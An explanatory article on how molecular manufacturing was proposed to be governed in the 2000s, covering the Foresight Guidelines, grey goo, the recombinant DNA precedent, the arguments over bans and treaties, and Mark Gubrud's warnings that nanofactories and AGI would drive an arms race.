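# Nanotechnology governance proposals of the 2000s and early thinking about the control of AGI

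## What was molecular manufacturing, and why was it expected to be hard to control?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which programmable molecular machines would build large products with atomic precision. It is also called molecular nanotechnology (MNT) or atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has achieved it, and it may not be feasible, as Umbrello and Baum noted in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018). Around 2000, a small group of technologists, lawyers and arms-control scholars debated how to govern it. Their proposals ranged from voluntary design rules to treaties, a single international administration and standing defences. Several of the first people to write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belonged to the same circles and formed their early opinions on regulation and bans during this debate.

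The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes molecular manufacturing, traces the idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who co-founded the institute, developed the question in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that the machines might escape human control. The book became the starting point for the later debate.

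### Three technologies under one name

By the early 2000s, "nanotechnology" covered technologies that had little in common except their small scale. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), a set of voluntary rules for developers, sorted these technologies into classes with very different risks.

Nanoscale materials are particles, tubes and coatings smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Companies were already selling them in 2006. These materials do not build anything, and the worry is that they may be toxic. People may inhale them or absorb them through the skin, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. Jacobstein expected extensions of existing workplace, medical and environmental rules to deal with this.

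Molecular manufacturing proper would use productive nanosystems, programmable molecular-scale machines that make other things. Jacobstein thought these might take more than a decade to develop. He thought the main risk came from the products rather than the machinery, because equipment that made parts for buildings and spacecraft could also make cheap, very strong conventional weapons in large quantities.

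Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that carries both the machinery needed to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine that has the tools but gets its instructions from outside is not an autonomous replicator, and neither is a factory that mass-produces some other product.

Of these, only the nanoscale materials existed, but the governance debate was mostly about the other two classes. The philosopher George Khushf reported in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2004) that the United States government allocated $774 million to nanotechnology in 2003, yet only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of building Drexler's machines.

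### How the machines would work

Drexler's basic machine was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would position molecules to build structures, including, in early accounts, copies of itself. Ordinary chemistry relies on molecules meeting by chance in solution. An assembler would instead carry a molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, using physical force to supply the energy needed for the new bond. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this mechanosynthesis. They also point out that, contrary to a common misreading, Drexler did not claim that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

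Later designs moved from the free-standing assembler towards the nanofactory, a self-contained machine, perhaps desktop-sized, that makes products by molecular manufacturing. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes molecular manufacturing as an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. In 1997, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a scheme in which the smallest machines would make nanoscale blocks, larger machines would join those into bigger blocks, and so on up to a product that a person could pick up. Jacobstein compared a single machine taken out of such a system to a light bulb, which stops working when pulled from its socket.

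People expected the technology to spread so fast because a nanofactory could make another nanofactory. An ordinary factory adds to the stock of goods at a steady rate, but if every nanofactory makes one more in each production cycle, their number doubles each time, and one becomes 2ⁿ after n cycles. If a cycle took a day, to use an illustrative figure, one nanofactory would become about a thousand in ten days and about a billion in thirty, as long as feedstock and power lasted.

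Researchers disagreed about whether any of this could work. Drexler thought it needed no new science, only a large engineering project comparable to the moon landing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, accused him of ignoring basic constraints on how atoms react. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that Chris Phoenix, a leading advocate of planning for the technology, had "very little doubt" in August 2003 that it would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. It had not arrived by 2013.

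### Accident, misuse, arms race and upheaval

Fear of a runaway accident is older than Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted self-reproducing machines and warned that using them unwisely could quickly lead to ecological disaster. In 1986 Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This scenario, in which autonomous replicators multiply in the wild and consume the living world, became known as grey goo.

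Drexler's circle soon argued that nobody would produce grey goo by mistake. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter written just after the Cold War, considers a replicator that can live in the wild and is held in check only by a built-in clock. The chapter compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch, and says that whoever installed the dynamite is at fault if the house blows up.

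There would also be little reason to give a machine the ability to forage. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would be harder to design and more expensive than one that runs on petrol, and it would break down more often. Merkle made the same point about bacteria, which have to synthesise all twenty amino acids and many other compounds from whatever they find. A machine in a factory gets its parts ready-made, so foraging would only waste time and energy. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a policy group that Phoenix co-founded, listed five capabilities that grey goo would need in one tiny package: moving about, shielding itself from its surroundings, digesting raw materials, fabricating parts and carrying a full set of instructions. Freitas and Merkle also take up this point.

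In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix published a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* arguing that manufacturing did not need general-purpose self-replicating assemblers. The institute's press release, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), called the fear of grey goo "overactive". The paper's argument is persuasive about accidents, because an engineer with ordinary aims would not need to build such an assembler. It does not apply to somebody who wants a destructive replicator and is prepared to work hard to build one.

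For that reason, the Foresight Institute chapter names abuse rather than accident as the chief danger. It argues that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually combine available designs into a dangerous replicator and release it, if only out of spite. The chapter describes this as unlikely to happen soon, because nerve gas was easier to make than any nanoweapon and no terrorist had yet destroyed a city with it. That reassurance looked weaker after 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway. By 2006, Jacobstein considered it possible that a determined group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators to spread in the natural environment.

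Molecular manufacturing could also be misused without replicators. CRN published a list of eleven risks in April 2003, and KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports that the list included weapons and surveillance devices that would be small, cheap, powerful and very numerous.

Security specialists worried most about an arms race. The physicist Mark Gubrud explained how one could arise in a 1997 paper whose abstract the Foresight Institute published. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that factories able to copy themselves would destabilise relations between roughly equal rivals. Whoever began a full-scale build-up first could pull ahead, so each side would feel pressure to start before the other. Once both had rearmed, whichever side struck first would have an advantage, because their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space.

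Gubrud expected the same result from any military production system fully automated by advanced AI, which he called "artificial general intelligence." That term, or AGI, now means an AI system able to do most tasks that need human intelligence. In his abstract, he treated the two technologies as one security problem, several years before most of the proposals for governing either.

Other writers considered how countries might compete over the technology. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a future in which Japan leads, Europe and the United States try to catch up, and military interest produces secret programmes on all sides. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay on a Dartmouth College website, follows Treder and Phoenix in suggesting that the first country with a nanofactory would be tempted to keep its lead by threatening military intervention to suppress development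 abroad. These are scenarios rather than forecasts from data, but they share the plausible premise that production speed matters more than existing stockpiles once a working prototype can go into mass production within days.

Even peaceful use would cause economic upheaval. *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006) predicted cheap, superior replacements for most durable goods and a substantial fraction of everything else. Mike Treder, CRN's other founder, considered the effect on countries that depend on exports. His essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), used China as an example. China might welcome the technology as a cure for poverty and pollution, but its economy relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he feared that violent struggles would follow if foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods. Countries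 that no longer trade with each other also have less reason to stay at peace, so economic disruption would intensify the arms race.

### Why control looked so difficult

Nuclear weapons were the natural comparison, and most of the pessimism about controlling molecular manufacturing came from how it would differ from them.

Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting access to enriched uranium and plutonium, which are rare and hard to make. Jacobstein contrasted these materials with carbon, which a mature nanofactory could use as its raw material. Governments could not slow the spread of nanofactories in the same way, because they cannot ration carbon.

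Civilian and military users would also own the same kind of machine. Jacobstein thought that molecular manufacturing resembled chemical technology more than chemical weapons, and that adding it wholesale to the weapons treaties could therefore be inappropriate. An inspector who found a nanofactory would learn very little, because its owner could change what it made by loading another file.

A product's design would be a file, and anyone with a copy could share it at almost no cost, as people do with software. *Corporate Cornucopia* treats this ease of duplication as a commercial difficulty, because it prevents a developer from capturing the value of an invention. The difficulty is worse for a government trying to contain a weapon design, because even a single leak might be too many, whereas a company can survive some piracy.

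Nanofactories that could build more nanofactories would also undermine export controls, which work on equipment that few suppliers can produce. A buyer who smuggled in one unrestricted nanofactory would need no further supplier. Phoenix listed a black market in nanofactories among the risks he foresaw.

Finally, the factories and their products would be hard to find because they would be small, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is a large industrial building. When the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced its founding, it described a weapon smaller than a mosquito and a self-contained factory that sits on a kitchen counter.

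All of this describes the mature technology. The first nanofactory would have to be built by other means, and the laboratories able to attempt it would probably be few and well funded. Control should therefore be easiest before the first machine works and much harder soon afterwards. Nobody knew how long the easier period would last. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix treated the time needed to reach exponential spread as a major variable in the whole assessment.

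Freitas and Merkle were less worried about replication itself. They noted that people have always lived with replicators and depend on them for many things, including beer. Jacobstein added that engineers could make artificial replicators safer than bacteria, which evolve quickly and feed on living matter. Both points are fair, but they concern what careful developers would do, while the difficulties with carbon, copying and concealment arise with careless or hostile ones.

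### Bill Joy's essay and the organisations

Few people outside this circle had followed the discussion before April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetics and robotics and warned that the three could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* (2000). His main concern was who would be able to use them. A press report in the archive of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) quotes him as saying that the new accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". The world had survived the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, but this did not reassure Joy much about the twenty-first.

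Joy's remedy was relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology because of its dangers. Accounts differ on how much he wanted to give up. Khushf writes that he rejected the whole group of technologies, while the introduction to inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) refers to research on self-replicating technologies such as nanobots. Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

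Three small organisations did much of the thinking that followed. On the AI side, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He coined the term Friendly AI for advanced AI designed to benefit humans and not harm them. The link with nanotechnology was partly social. Khushf observed that the transhumanists and Extropians, futurist movements that hoped to transform humanity through technology, had adopted Drexler's vision and often connected it with AI.

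Phoenix and Treder founded CRN in December 2002, with headquarters in New York. They saw their role as mainly educational but also planned to develop workable proposals. They wanted "effective administration" of the technology to limit malicious use.

The Foresight Institute was the oldest of the three. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986, and like CRN, it wanted molecular manufacturing to succeed. In February 1999 it brought a dozen people together for a weekend in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for developers. They were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared. The institute invited Joy to its next workshop session, in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. It then put a revised version on the web for open review.

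## What did the Foresight Guidelines ask of developers?

The Foresight Guidelines were a voluntary code of practice for anyone developing molecular manufacturing. They were meant to get developers to adopt sensible controls before governments imposed badly informed ones. They left open whether governments would need to add more controls, and said this would depend partly on how well the voluntary ones worked.

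### From Monterey to the scorecards

The Monterey workshop ran from 19 to 21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute sponsored it with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), a research foundation in Palo Alto. The participants included Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Neil Jacobstein of IMM, who became the main author of later versions of the guidelines. The others were the law professor Glenn Reynolds, James Bennett, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. Merkle attached a draft of the guidelines to his testimony to Congress that June.

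The first public version, numbered 3.7, appeared in June 2000, after Robert Freitas had critiqued the text and Merkle and Jacobstein had revised it. The press release, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), includes an endorsement from James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex. He wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to fund advanced nanotechnology only if researchers pledged to follow the Guidelines. Zyvex was the first company to support them, but its endorsement was hardly independent, since Merkle and Freitas both worked there.

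For version 4 in 2004, Jacobstein turned the text into scorecards like those companies use in quality-control programmes. Professionals and companies each marked themselves from 0 to 5 on eight items, and governments did so on eleven. The Foresight Institute said that precise scoring was unnecessary at this stage, because the aim was to move from loose recommendations to some assessment of compliance.

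Version 6 followed in April 2006, just in time for a presentation to a US Senate committee, as Christine Peterson announced on the institute's website. By then Jacobstein conceded that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get the Guidelines accepted.

### The design rules

The central rule of the 2000 Foresight Guidelines was that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other design rules were ways to meet this requirement.

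A developer could make a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. Freitas and Merkle define a vitamin part as a component that a replicator needs for its copies but cannot make, so somebody has to supply it. By one count, their proposed assembler would need only acetylene and a single type of vitamin molecule. Under this rule, a machine that escaped from a factory might find plenty of carbon outside, but it could make only as many copies as the vitamins that escaped with it allowed.

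The broadcast architecture guards against machines that act on their own by keeping the plans in one central computer, which sends instructions to many simple constructors. The constructors carry out each step as they receive it. The assembler Drexler described in 1986 instead carried a complete set of plans in its memory. A 1980 NASA study of self-copying lunar factories had already pointed out that this was unnecessary, because people on Earth could send the instructions. Freitas and Merkle compare the broadcast design to a living cell, where the nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins to order.

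If a machine carried its own blueprint, the Foresight Guidelines asked developers to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense. This would prevent the machines from evolving. The guidelines also recommended encrypted instruction sets to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation.

Other rules dealt with lost machines, broken machines and unauthorized copies. A termination date would stop a machine that its owner had forgotten. Developers could route the control signals through the whole device, so a piece that broke off would stop working. Audit trails would let an investigator count the copies and trace them back to their maker.

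None of these safeguards had to work alone. Jacobstein cited Freitas and Merkle's catalogue of 137 replicator design properties and treated each property as a possible place for a control. He argued that enough layers of control could make a replicator "arbitrarily safe". For example, if three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a billion times. This calculation doesn't hold if the failures share a cause, such as a manufacturer skipping all three safeguards to save money.

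Freitas and Merkle had a stricter standard, which they called inherent safety. A replicator meets it if its design makes it unable to survive a mutation or evolve, and if it neither competes with living things for resources nor uses them as raw material. Their assembler would contain a lot of carbon, as living things do, but they argued that the two would not compete because the assembler would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane.

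### A lost signal and a mutation

Suppose a constructor in a sealed vessel receives its instructions as pulses of pressure, the method Drexler suggested in *Nanosystems* (1992). It is halfway through building a copy of itself when the vessel cracks and it drifts out, where the pulses no longer reach it. It has no stored plans, so it cannot finish the copy. An operator could likewise stop every constructor in the vessel by switching off the transmitter.

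This makes the transmitter the weak point. Freitas and Merkle count it as an advantage that operators can quickly redirect the constructors to build something new, but an intruder who took over the transmitter could do the same. Encrypting the instructions would help, provided the constructors ignored unencrypted commands and the intruder did not have the key.

Mutation is a harder problem. Freitas and Merkle explain that evolution needs multiplication, heredity and variation. A self-copying machine must multiply, and its copies must resemble it, so engineers can prevent evolution only by removing variation.

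Suppose a machine carrying its own blueprint makes one mistake when copying it. If the blueprint is unencrypted, the mistake might change the length of a single rod. Most such changes would harm the machine, but a few might produce one that still worked and perhaps copied itself faster, and its descendants would inherit the change. If the developer has encrypted the blueprint, as the Guidelines recommended, the same mistake scrambles the decoded text, and the new machine has no usable blueprint.

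A checksum can also stop the mutant. The machine calculates a number from its instructions and compares it with the correct value. If the two differ, it stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. With a 64-bit checksum, for example, randomly garbled instructions would pass about once in 18 billion billion tries.

Both methods check the blueprint, but a defect can also spread through the machinery. Phoenix gave the example of a faulty robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint has not changed. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape to other proteins without any change in DNA. A badly made lever might reliably produce the same defect in every lever it helped to make. Neither encryption nor a checksum would detect this. Broadcasting the instructions would not prevent it either, since the defective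 lever would be carrying out correct instructions. The operator could still stop the machines by ending the broadcast.

Yudkowsky wanted designers to audit a replicator against the mutations that were likely to occur. He also thought engineered replicators were less likely to evolve than living things. Living things evolve easily because evolution produced them, whereas an engineer's design tends to contain precise patterns that break when something changes. This seems right as a general tendency, but a few mutants might still be viable, and even one could matter if it copied itself quickly.

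### Who could have the machines?

The drafters hoped that molecular manufacturing would help the four-fifths of humanity that they described as desperate for material wealth. They therefore proposed that anyone could have its products, unless access posed a risk to global security. But the capability to develop the technology would go, "whenever possible", only to responsible actors who had agreed to use the Guidelines.

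Under this rule, a family would not have to sign anything to buy a house or medical device made by a nanofactory, but a laboratory would have to accept the Guidelines before obtaining the tools to design new manufacturing systems.

In version 4, Jacobstein relaxed the rule to restrict only self-replicating manufacturing capability. Special-purpose systems that could not replicate themselves would be open to everyone unless their capabilities posed a specific risk. In return, anyone who wanted advanced forms of the technology would have to admit third-party inspectors, who would protect trade secrets.

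The rule still required someone to decide who counted as responsible. In version 6, Jacobstein admitted that there were "obvious difficulties" in getting countries to agree on this. The rule also depended on developers keeping control of their designs. The Guidelines asked them to adopt security measures against unplanned distribution, but a laboratory that had signed could still lose a file.

### Incentives and sanctions

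The Guidelines were voluntary, so they proposed insurance discounts as an incentive for developers who certified that they complied. Joy's suggestion to require developers to carry insurance would have made this incentive much stronger, because a discount means little to a company that can go without insurance.

The Foresight Institute compared the approach to how society has responded to the misuse of cars, by making them safer, holding drivers legally responsible and requiring them to have insurance. The comparison is less helpful for the worst risks. Car insurers can set premiums from long accident records, but molecular manufacturing had no such records, and no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere.

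In 2000 the drafters wanted to put those who refused to follow the Guidelines at a disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. By 2004 the list also included research funding, designs, software and hardware. Von Ehr's proposed pledge would have worked in a similar way and was probably the most practical of these ideas, because the early laboratories would need outside money. But the funders would have had to agree to it, and a military agency that feared falling behind might not want to turn away a capable team. The Guidelines also called for legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution for accidental or deliberate misuse of the technology.

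The Foresight Guidelines predicted that they would eventually become specific enough to form the basis of enforceable law. They mentioned laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties as possible tools. They accepted that enforcement would always be imperfect, but suggested that unpredictable inspections followed by swift and certain consequences might deter most violations.

If inspectors chose one laboratory in five at random each year, a given laboratory would have only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a visit for five years. That would worry a company with customers and investors, but it would not affect a laboratory that the inspectors did not know about. The drafters warned that excessively strict rules could drive research underground.

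### The recombinant DNA precedent

In 2004 Jacobstein wrote that "soft law" and professional norms might in some cases be as effective as binding law. Two years later he called them at least as effective. His main evidence in both versions was the rules for recombinant DNA that the United States National Institutes of Health had drawn up in the 1970s.

In 1972, scientists showed they could join genes from very different organisms and multiply the result in bacteria. Some feared that a cancer-causing gene might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. A committee of prominent scientists proposed a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met for three days at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume them. They agreed to use special laboratories and procedures, and weakened bacteria that could survive only under laboratory conditions, with the strictest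 containment for the most dangerous experiments.

A bacterium that can live only in a laboratory is the biological equivalent of the Foresight Guidelines' machine that needs an artificial vitamin. The Foresight drafters were impressed that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review under the NIH rules even though they did not have to. The NIH later relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious" but did not mind, because developers could relax them in the same way.

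James Lewis, in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (2009), explained why the precedent might not apply. Recombinant DNA already existed in 1975, and scientists were waiting for rules so that they could continue their experiments. Nobody was waiting for rules on self-replicating nanotechnology, which Lewis thought was still decades away. He thought the nanomaterials already on sale were a better comparison.

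He also noted that nobody had documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar. The scientists who had thought the risk small were right, but this weakens the precedent. The NIH rules showed that researchers would accept inconvenient precautions, but those precautions never faced a severe test because there was apparently no serious danger.

The Asilomar precedent is weakest on military use. The scientists there deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety, and Lewis believed that a broader meeting would have failed to settle even that. Jacobstein wrote in version 6 that countries had violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry". Voluntary rules therefore worked among biologists, who wanted to publish and keep the public's trust, but did not restrain weapons programmes,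 where those motives were absent.

The Foresight drafters knew that governments would want molecular manufacturing. In the press release for version 3.7, Merkle argued for vigorous research partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". A government developing the technology in secret would have little reason to submit its plans for review. The NIH rules are a reasonable model for preventing accidents in open laboratories, but they offer almost no evidence that self-regulation can restrain a military competitor.

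### Safe Exponential Manufacturing

Much of version 3.7 was about how to build replicators safely. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler dismissed free-standing replicators as unnecessary, which gave Jacobstein a reason to change the rules.

Freitas, in *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* (2006), quotes the main claims of Phoenix and Drexler's paper. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory would not need to move about, use natural resources or change through small mutations, and that the construction of dangerous self-replicating machines "can and should be prohibited".

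Jacobstein wrote the argument into version 4. The drafters had told developers in 2000 how to make replicators safe. Under the 2004 scorecards, professionals and companies were to design manufacturing systems without any self-replicating machines, and to avoid such machines elsewhere except in "approved and controlled circumstances". The older rules about artificial materials and scrambled blueprints still applied to "self-replicating machines (if any)".

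As the paper's title indicates, exponential growth remained possible because one nanofactory could still make another. Version 4 counted a machine as self-replicating only if it held its own instructions, so its restriction on self-replicating capability would not cover a general-purpose nanofactory without stored instructions. The rule granting open access would not cover it either, because that rule applied to special-purpose systems. Version 4 therefore had no clear rule on access to such a nanofactory, the machine that mattered most in an arms race.

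Phoenix and Drexler wrote that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment, so they treated the danger as a problem of military competition and arms control. They did not claim that their design would prevent an arms race. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from strategic competition between countries.

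The Guidelines moved only partway in this direction. According to Lewis, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt observed in 2006 that the Guidelines seemed to treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half of the individual guidelines dealt with it. Her criticism is fair, because if the main danger was a government or criminal group making weapons in an ordinary nanofactory, rules against accidental replication addressed a smaller problem.

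### Developers who would not comply

Every safeguard in the Guidelines depended on the designer choosing to include it. A hostile designer could store the plans on board instead of broadcasting them, choose a fuel that is common in nature, and leave out the termination date. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering a design, but it does not restrain the designer, who holds the key.

Freitas accepted this in 2006. He pointed out that nearly every technology has safe and dangerous forms, and that having one does not rule out the other. Explosives range from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas quotes, thought grey goo would have almost no military or commercial value but could be useful for blackmail. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because people had written many computer viruses despite having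 little to gain from them.

The design rules could still be useful despite this objection. Most engineers want their products to be safe, and their employers want to avoid lawsuits, so a shared set of good designs could prevent many accidents at low cost. It could also make violations easier to recognise, since an inspector who found a machine that stored a full set of plans and needed no artificial materials would know something was wrong.

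In version 6 of the guidelines, Jacobstein wrote that most guidelines and embedded controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He thought that defending against such an adversary might require active monitoring and an "immune system" that could detect and disable hostile machines. Developers could not provide these merely by following the design rules.

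## Could a ban or a treaty have worked?

The Foresight drafters doubted that a ban on molecular manufacturing would work. Some arms-control specialists were more hopeful about treaties, especially those that limited weapons but not the underlying technology. Much of the disagreement arose because the drafters were considering a tiny minority who would continue the work in secret, while the specialists worried mainly about governments with large military budgets.

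### The 99.99 per cent argument

The Foresight Institute's guidelines of June 2000 accepted that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but argued that a 99.99 per cent effective ban "would result in development and deployment by the 0.01%" who ignored it. The drafters similarly worried that adding molecular manufacturing to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons might only put the United States and other law-abiding countries at an economic and military disadvantage. They saw reasonable arguments for and against a treaty, and as a group they did not endorse one.

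The drafters did not say what the 0.01 per cent was a percentage of. It cannot have been countries, because 0.01 per cent of the world's 200 or so countries is less than one. If they meant researchers, and 100,000 people would otherwise have worked on the technology, ten would remain. They probably chose the figure for effect, but the unit matters because a government can do things that ten researchers cannot.

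The argument against a ban holds only if four things are true: someone would evade it, even a small group of evaders could develop the technology, one such success would be about as bad as open development by everyone, and any delay from the ban would be worth little.

Somebody would almost certainly evade a ban. Jacobstein's example was the treaty against biological weapons. The main offender was the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But the Soviet Union was a superpower with its own network of state laboratories, so although its conduct is good evidence that governments cheat, it is no evidence that a tiny minority could build an advanced technology alone.

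Whether a small group could succeed is much more doubtful. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, expected a serious effort to cost billions of dollars and to occupy as many designers, experimenters and theorists as a country could find. He thought it foolish to suppose that a small team could succeed in the near term. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, doubted that terrorist groups could develop even the less exotic nanotechnology weapons by themselves. He thought they were much more likely to get such weapons through exports or leaks from the countries that had developed them. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, likewise expected terrorists to steal from an advanced research base that someone else had built.

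If Altmann and Howard are right, the 99.99 per cent argument has a serious gap, because it assumes that evaders could carry on regardless of what everyone else did. Evaders would depend on other people's designs, instruments and trained staff, and a ban that closed the large programmes would cut off much of that supply.

But Gubrud thought the cost of an attempt would fall steeply over time, so countries that could not afford a crash programme might still succeed soon after the leaders. Chemistry and computing would keep improving under a ban on assemblers, and each improvement would make the ban cheaper to evade.

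A surprise discovery could also lower the cost suddenly. Howard recalled that in 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr thought nobody could build an atomic bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Bohr was right about the scale of the effort, but he had not foreseen that reactors would turn common uranium into plutonium, a second bomb material. Howard worried that a similar discovery might make dangerous nanotechnology much easier to build. A small group was therefore unlikely to pose a threat in the early years of a ban, but the threat would become more plausible over time.

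Whether one group developing the technology despite a ban would be as bad as open development depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 groups would develop the technology if it were legal, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. A disaster within the first year is practically certain. If a ban stops all but one group, the chance falls to 1 per cent. People who defy a ban are probably more dangerous than the average developer, but even if the remaining group has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the ban makes the world in this example much safer.

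The example leaves out the difficulty of defence, which is the best reason to fear a lone evader. Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, pointed out that if a rogue country developed the technology, only a country that had broken the ban with a secret programme of its own could defend itself. Gubrud partly answered this by predicting that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanosystems had become very refined. Law-abiding countries might therefore have time to catch up with a rogue government, but nuclear weapons would not deter a group that wanted to release a destructive replicator.

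The drafters' argument about bans does not consider delay. Vandermolen, who opposed a ban, granted that it would delay the dangers. Governments could use that time to negotiate, and Gubrud thought it much easier to set up controls while countries were at peace than to stop an arms race that had already begun.

Yet Gubrud also argued that delay could be dangerous. If assemblers arrived when AI and other technologies were more advanced, the step from first breakthrough to full deployment would probably be too fast to control. An earlier arrival would give people a better chance to get used to factories that build factories. Delay would also prolong poverty and disease if the technology could relieve them, as Jacobstein stressed. The extra years would be valuable if governments used them to prepare, but a ban alone could not make them do so.

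### The softer wording of 2006

Jacobstein repeated the argument in version 6 of the Guidelines but made two changes. He now wrote that an imperfect ban "could result in" development by the people who evaded it, not that it would. He also limited the sentence about a perfect ban to the risks of "certain forms of molecular nanotechnology", rather than those of the whole field.

Besides the biological weapons treaty, he cited international cooperation to restrict nuclear weapons, which had been "partially effective" for several decades, although he noted that the raw materials for them were scarce. This is an awkward precedent for the 99.99 per cent argument of 2000. Several countries have built nuclear weapons despite the restrictions, so the whole effort would count as a failure by that argument's standard, but most people would prefer a world with a handful of nuclear powers to one with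 fifty.

Jacobstein had become more open to treaties as well. He still opposed adding general manufacturing systems to the weapons treaties but thought that adding particular weapons might sometimes be appropriate. He suggested that tiny sensors could make treaties easier to verify, at least when the inspectors had better technology than the people they were inspecting. Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who had attended the Monterey workshop, supplied an analysis for version 4 in which his students pointed out that existing treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology.

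### Why Gubrud thought an armed peace would fail

In his paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Gubrud argued against American military planners who expected new technology to keep the United States dominant. He thought they had learned the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States and its allies defeated an isolated country whose equipment was a generation behind. He believed a war between equals would be very different. He expected several countries to develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time, after a race that would probably begin once assemblers seemed about five years' work away.

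The paper also covered AGI, by which Gubrud meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They had to be usable in practically any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

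He believed this mattered for security because people, rather than materials or machines, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Even highly motivated engineers got tired, made mistakes and went home at night. People also resisted senseless wars and futile arms races. AGI would remove these limits, and a government could make as many copies as its hardware allowed, without spending twenty years educating each one.

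Gubrud added that a fully automated production system is, by definition, potentially able to reproduce itself. Ordinary automated factories would do this much more slowly than nanofactories, but their number could still grow exponentially. He therefore expected AGI to create much the same dangers even if assemblers proved unworkable. The worst case was for both to arrive together, because AGI would speed up the design of nanosystems and assemblers could in turn build far more powerful computers.

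### The cost of starting two hours late

Gubrud feared both arms-race instability, which is the pressure to build first, and crisis instability, which is the pressure to mobilise or attack first.

Gubrud suggested that a mature self-copying system might reproduce in as little as fifteen minutes, and that each generation lost would put a country at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. He did not work out longer delays, but the disadvantage would double with each generation. If two countries begin with equal stocks and one starts half an hour late, or two generations, its rival will have four times as many machines. After a two-hour delay, or eight generations, the rival will have 256 times as many. Gubrud thought that even a "few-to-one" advantage might be enough to assure the success of a first strike, so a country could fall dangerously behind in half an hour.

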